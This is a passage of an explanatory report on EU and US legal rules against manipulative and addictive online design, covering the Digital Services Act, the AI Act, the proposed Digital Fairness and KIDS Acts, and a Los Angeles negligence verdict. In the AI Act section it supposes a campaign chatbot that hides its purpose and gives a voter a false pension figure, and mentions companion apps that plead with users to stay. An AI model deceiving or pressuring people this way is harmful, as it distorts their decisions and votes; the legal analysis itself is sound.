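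One reason to expect system-level measures to do more than individual ones is that they reach more people. A course that raises discernment by 20 points but reaches only 2% of users adds an average of 0.4 points across all users, while a ranking change that adds one point for everybody adds more than twice that. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a search engine experiment in ten countries, in which moving unreliable websites down the results cut engagement with misinformation by more than half. But they acknowledge that evidence on system-level measures is limited, partly because companies restrict access to data, so their view that the business model outweighs individual measures is a judgement rather than a measured result.

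Individual measures could do harm if they made people less willing to support reform. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people who could choose a green-energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told them how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The same may not happen with online services, but the result suggests that those who promote boosts should be candid about how much boosts can achieve.

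Defenders of boosts reply that experts who redesign a service also steer its users, and that the people who moved unreliable websites down the search results first had to decide which ones were unreliable. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that citizens' assemblies could oversee such ratings of reliability. That would make the decision more democratic, but a reader who disagreed with it would still find the site further down her results. She may never notice the change in ranking, which makes it harder to refuse than a skill she can choose not to use.

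The two approaches can also work together. Scharfbillig and colleagues propose requiring platforms to offer tools like one sec, which would place the cost on the company and leave the decision to the user. The effect would depend largely on the default setting. If the pause is off until someone looks for it, it will mostly reach people who already want to cut down, like the volunteers in the 2023 experiment. If it is on from the start, many people will leave it on, making it an ordinary nudge.

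## Legal rules on manipulative and addictive design

A company that sells attention has little reason to slow its users down unless a law requires it. The European Union (EU) has written the most detailed rules of this kind, while in the United States much of the pressure on companies has come from lawsuits. The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it protects | What someone must prove | Whom it binds | Status |
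|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Users' free and informed decisions | The interface deceives users, manipulates them or materially impairs their decisions | Online platforms, except small ones | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Health, minors, fundamental rights, public debate and elections | The company failed to assess or reduce a serious risk | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force |
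| AI Act, Article 5 | Informed decisions, where significant harm is likely | A manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and actual or likely harm | Companies that supply or use AI systems | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Consumers' decisions | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or distort, or is on a blacklist | Every trader with an online interface | Proposal |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Consumers' control over their use | A feature encourages compulsive use and users cannot switch it off | Traders whose services have such features | Proposal |
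| KIDS Act | Minors | The service breaks an age limit or a design rule | Social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and AI chatbots | Proposal |
| Negligence law in California | People whom careless design injures | Carelessness was a substantial cause of the injury | The companies that the injured person sues | Verdict under appeal |

### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It bars platforms from using their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, or to otherwise materially impair users' ability to make "free and informed decisions". A regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive users, and the decision need not involve money.

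The exceptions to Article 25 remove much of its protection. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or data-protection law already covers. Cookie pop-ups fall under data-protection law and hidden subscription charges under consumer law, so Article 25 does not cover most of the dark patterns that researchers have measured. It also applies only to services that publish what their users post, which excludes a streaming service that shows its own catalogue.

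Article 25 can still protect the cues people use to judge what they read. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a blue "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. The rest of the case concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data. X has challenged the fine in court.

### Systemic risks and the TikTok cases

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks that their design and recommender systems create, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The risks listed in the law include harm to minors, harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes".

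To enforce these articles, the Commission has to show that a company handled a risk badly, not that any user has a diagnosable addiction. The dispute over the word "addictive" therefore matters less here than in medicine.

In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission thinks that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risks of these features. It argues that constantly rewarding users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", and that people can dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders too easily.

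The Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026, this time about "rabbit holes", in which a recommender system keeps offering someone more of the same kind of material. TikTok denies the accusations, and it can reply or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision on either set of findings. A decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

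"Autopilot" is a fair description of the absent-minded scrolling that some users of the research app Chirp reported, but it does not describe how people judge the claims they see while scrolling. The idea of a rabbit hole is more relevant to belief because it concerns which material reaches someone. To show an effect on political judgement, the Commission would also need evidence of what users came to think, and how.

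### Manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation takes effect only if an AI system meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so materially distorts their behaviour.
3. It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
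4. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also covers distortion that the developer did not intend. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where distortion and significant harm follow. The listed vulnerabilities do not include passing moods such as loneliness.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot hides its purpose, gives the woman on the bus a false figure for what the pension tax would cost her parents, and so changes her vote. The first three conditions may well be met. The fourth, significant harm, is harder to establish because the Act's preamble describes such harm mainly in terms of health and financial interests. Secret ballots also make a changed vote difficult to prove. A regulator could argue that the chatbot harmed voters as a group, which the Act's wording allows. But if the chatbot had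 used only true, well-chosen facts, like many of the claims in the persuasion experiments, it might not meet even the first condition.

The companion apps that plead with users to stay would probably also fall outside Article 5. In the experiment on farewells, the most effective message kept people for little more than an extra minute, which is far from significant harm. Repeated pressure on someone who depends on the app might cause such harm, though.

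### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the directive "pre-dated the data and attention economy". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

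Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It borrows from Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the shops, newspapers and streaming services that Article 25 does not cover. Its purpose is narrower, however, because it refers to practices that distort consumers' "economic behaviour", while Article 25 protects "free and informed decisions" in general.

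A blacklist of ten designs would make some cases much easier to prove, because a regulator would only have to show that a company used a listed design, without proving that it changed anyone's choice. The list in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras, nagging pop-ups and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Experiments on American consumers support the ban on complicated refusals in particular, since obstruction was among the most effective dark patterns tested. The Commission could add new designs to the list without a new law.

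A change to the definition of "transactional decision" matters more for feeds. The test in EU consumer law is whether a practice leads people to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. They see this as clarifying how the directive has come to be understood. It would let regulators challenge a design that keeps people scrolling, even if they buy nothing.

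The proposal deals with addictive features in Article 17. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, users must be able to disable features that companies design to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. These include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks. 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese business report on the draft, adds notifications unrelated to the user's activity and AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. The companion apps that plead with users would therefore fit Article 17 much better than they fit the AI Act.

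Because the definition depends on purpose or foreseeable effect, a company's A/B tests could be evidence. A test showing that streaks bring people back more often would make that effect foreseeable. But more frequent use is not necessarily compulsive, and the regulator would still have to tell the two apart.

Large fines would depend on a companion law to reform enforcement. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that this law would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover and give the Commission power to investigate infringements that affect much of the EU.

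### Who has to press the switch

Much of the criticism concerns Article 17's reliance on users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects that people must protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. The Commission had considered requiring companies to switch such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, fears that the new controls could become as tiresome as cookie banners.

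Research on defaults supports this criticism. Pre-ticked boxes greatly increased acceptance of cookies, and few people may care enough about autoplay to search for a setting, even if they would be happy without it. Viewers who had tried Netflix without autoplay disagreed about whether to turn it back on. Switching it off by default would have given both groups what they wanted, though those who liked it would have had to spend a few seconds turning it on.

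Some viewers wanted autoplay back, which also supports the Commission's concern about the consumer experience. In response, Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in to such features. Those respondents chose to take part and already wanted action, so the figure is weak evidence of what most users prefer.

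The proposal contains one defence against a second round of cookie banners. Sibony and colleagues list an article that forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company that hid the off switch behind four menus, or kept asking users to reverse their decision, would risk breaking this rule. But the rule cannot help people who never think to look for the switch.

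Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies could cite the off switch to defend addictive features that might already break the general ban on manipulation. A feed that exploited people's compulsions would still be unfair if it had an off switch that almost nobody used.

### What the industry objects to

Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing EU law already dealt with these harms. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* accepts that some of the new law's goals overlap with existing rules but finds that the argument has only "surface appeal". The exceptions to Article 25 support this view. So do the limits of consumer law, which often requires a long case-by-case assessment of unfairness and has not stopped dark patterns from spreading.

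The law firm Freshfields warned that prescriptive design rules would make services more alike and so leave consumers with less choice. It also thought limits on personalisation might cause "fatigue and confusion". Supporters of stronger rules also worry about fatigue, but they conclude that companies should have to provide a better default.

ITIF objects that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. This points to a serious problem for enforcement, though it would be less serious if the law tied the terms to evidence that users regretted the extra time.

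According to 张, the Commission estimates that the rules would benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, at a continuing cost to businesses of €678 million. The benefit would be about 20 times the cost, but any value for lost time depends on how much use people would rather have avoided, which is hard to measure.

Companies have also lobbied for weaker rules. According to an account by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, republished by the business and human rights monitor BHRRC, the options under consideration in early 2025 included turning features off by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The Commission later dropped the first option, but this does not prove that lobbying was the reason.

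### Protecting minors

The Commission is willing to go further for children. The DSA already requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission explained this duty in more than 60 pages of guidelines, which cover private accounts by default and changes to recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

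The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would turn much of this into binding law. Young people would have to be at least 15 to open their own accounts on social networks and video platforms. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* describes the age limit as a small part of the proposal. The proposal has more than 40 articles, which also include a long list of design requirements and rules on how services check a user's age.

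Dreyer also explains why the draft deals almost entirely with design. Protecting young people from unsuitable media used to mean judging content, which in the EU is a cultural matter for the member states. Rules about how a service works avoid that obstacle.

### The Los Angeles verdict and free speech

American lawyers have focused on design for a similar reason. Section 230, a federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so people seeking compensation try to show that the service itself harmed them.

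In a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. accused Meta and Google's YouTube of designing their services in ways that addicted her as a child. The court heard that she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. She said that beauty filters and recommended content fed her anxiety about her appearance, and that she later became severely depressed. Her lawyers produced an internal Meta document from 2015 that discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them. In March the jury found both companies liable, and K.G.M. was awarded $6 million.

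She had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial cause of her injuries. This test of cause is much more demanding than the DSA's because it concerns one person, whose difficulties might have had several causes. The focus on one person also makes the verdict weak evidence about users in general. The court later refused to order a new trial, and Meta appealed. The verdict does not bind other juries, but Clay Calvert, a media law specialist whom 张 quotes, expects that a series of similar verdicts would force companies to rethink their designs.

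The main constitutional objection is that a feed is a form of speech. The US First Amendment protects a newspaper editor's choice of stories and layout, and companies claim the same protection for how they select and present posts. On this view, a jury that treats a feed as a defective product because people cannot stop watching it could do the same to a gripping television series. Companies might also remove lawful material to avoid being sued. A further argument is that an endless feed can hardly cause harm by itself, since it would not keep people awake if the posts were dull.

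The last point is weakened by the fact that content may be necessary for the harm without being its only cause. Netflix viewers without autoplay watched less than those with it, although both groups had the same catalogue. The difference was an effect of autoplay, which a court could restrict without restricting any films.

Ranking is harder to separate from speech, because it determines which posts people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices as expressive when they apply their own content standards to decide what a feed includes. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A system like X's, which ranks posts by predicted clicks and replies, is closer to that kind of feed than a newspaper's front page is, although X also applies content rules.

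If American courts drew the line there, they could allow rules on autoplay, streaks and notifications and still protect many rankings. The features that take up people's time would then be easier to regulate than the system that selects their political news.

### How far the rules reach political judgement

European consumer law has a similar limit. The Commission justifies the Digital Fairness Act by the risks to consumers' "economic interests" and to their mental and physical well-being, and the new rules cover addictive design only as far as it is a commercial practice between a business and a consumer. If the woman on the bus means to stay for ten minutes but stays for an hour, the wider definition of a transactional decision covers her lost time. Believing the false claim about pensions is not a transactional decision, and a political party that campaigns for her vote is not normally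 a trader.

The proposal's rules on advertising touch on politics but do not regulate it directly. They would bar traders from targeting advertisements with sensitive personal data, which under EU law includes political opinions. The Commission's preferred option had also included a broader ban on advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform regulation, had called for consumer law to cover every online influence on the "citizen-consumer". Even that approach would work through businesses' duties to their customers.

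A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, deals with citizens more directly. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor, and targeting them online with personal data requires explicit consent. The regulation does not govern how an ordinary feed ranks posts that are not advertisements, such as a cousin's post about pensions.

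The DSA's reference to civic discourse and elections remains the broadest legal basis for action on feeds. A regulator could use evidence such as the experiment on X's algorithm, in which switching to the ranked feed changed people's views on several political issues. The regulator would then have to explain why the change was harmful. People may change their minds for good reasons, and a chronological feed is not a neutral standard, because it favours whoever posts most often. An authority that decided which ranking produced the right opinions would itself threaten citizens' independent judgement.

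Rules can protect users' decisions about their sources without regulating their opinions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking posts that does not use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had undermined this choice because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had left it. The campaign group Bits of Freedom had brought the case shortly before a national election. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice, and Meta appealed. The court held that people who had chosen another feed should be able to keep it, and it could reach this decision without determining how the profiled feed had affected anyone's political views.
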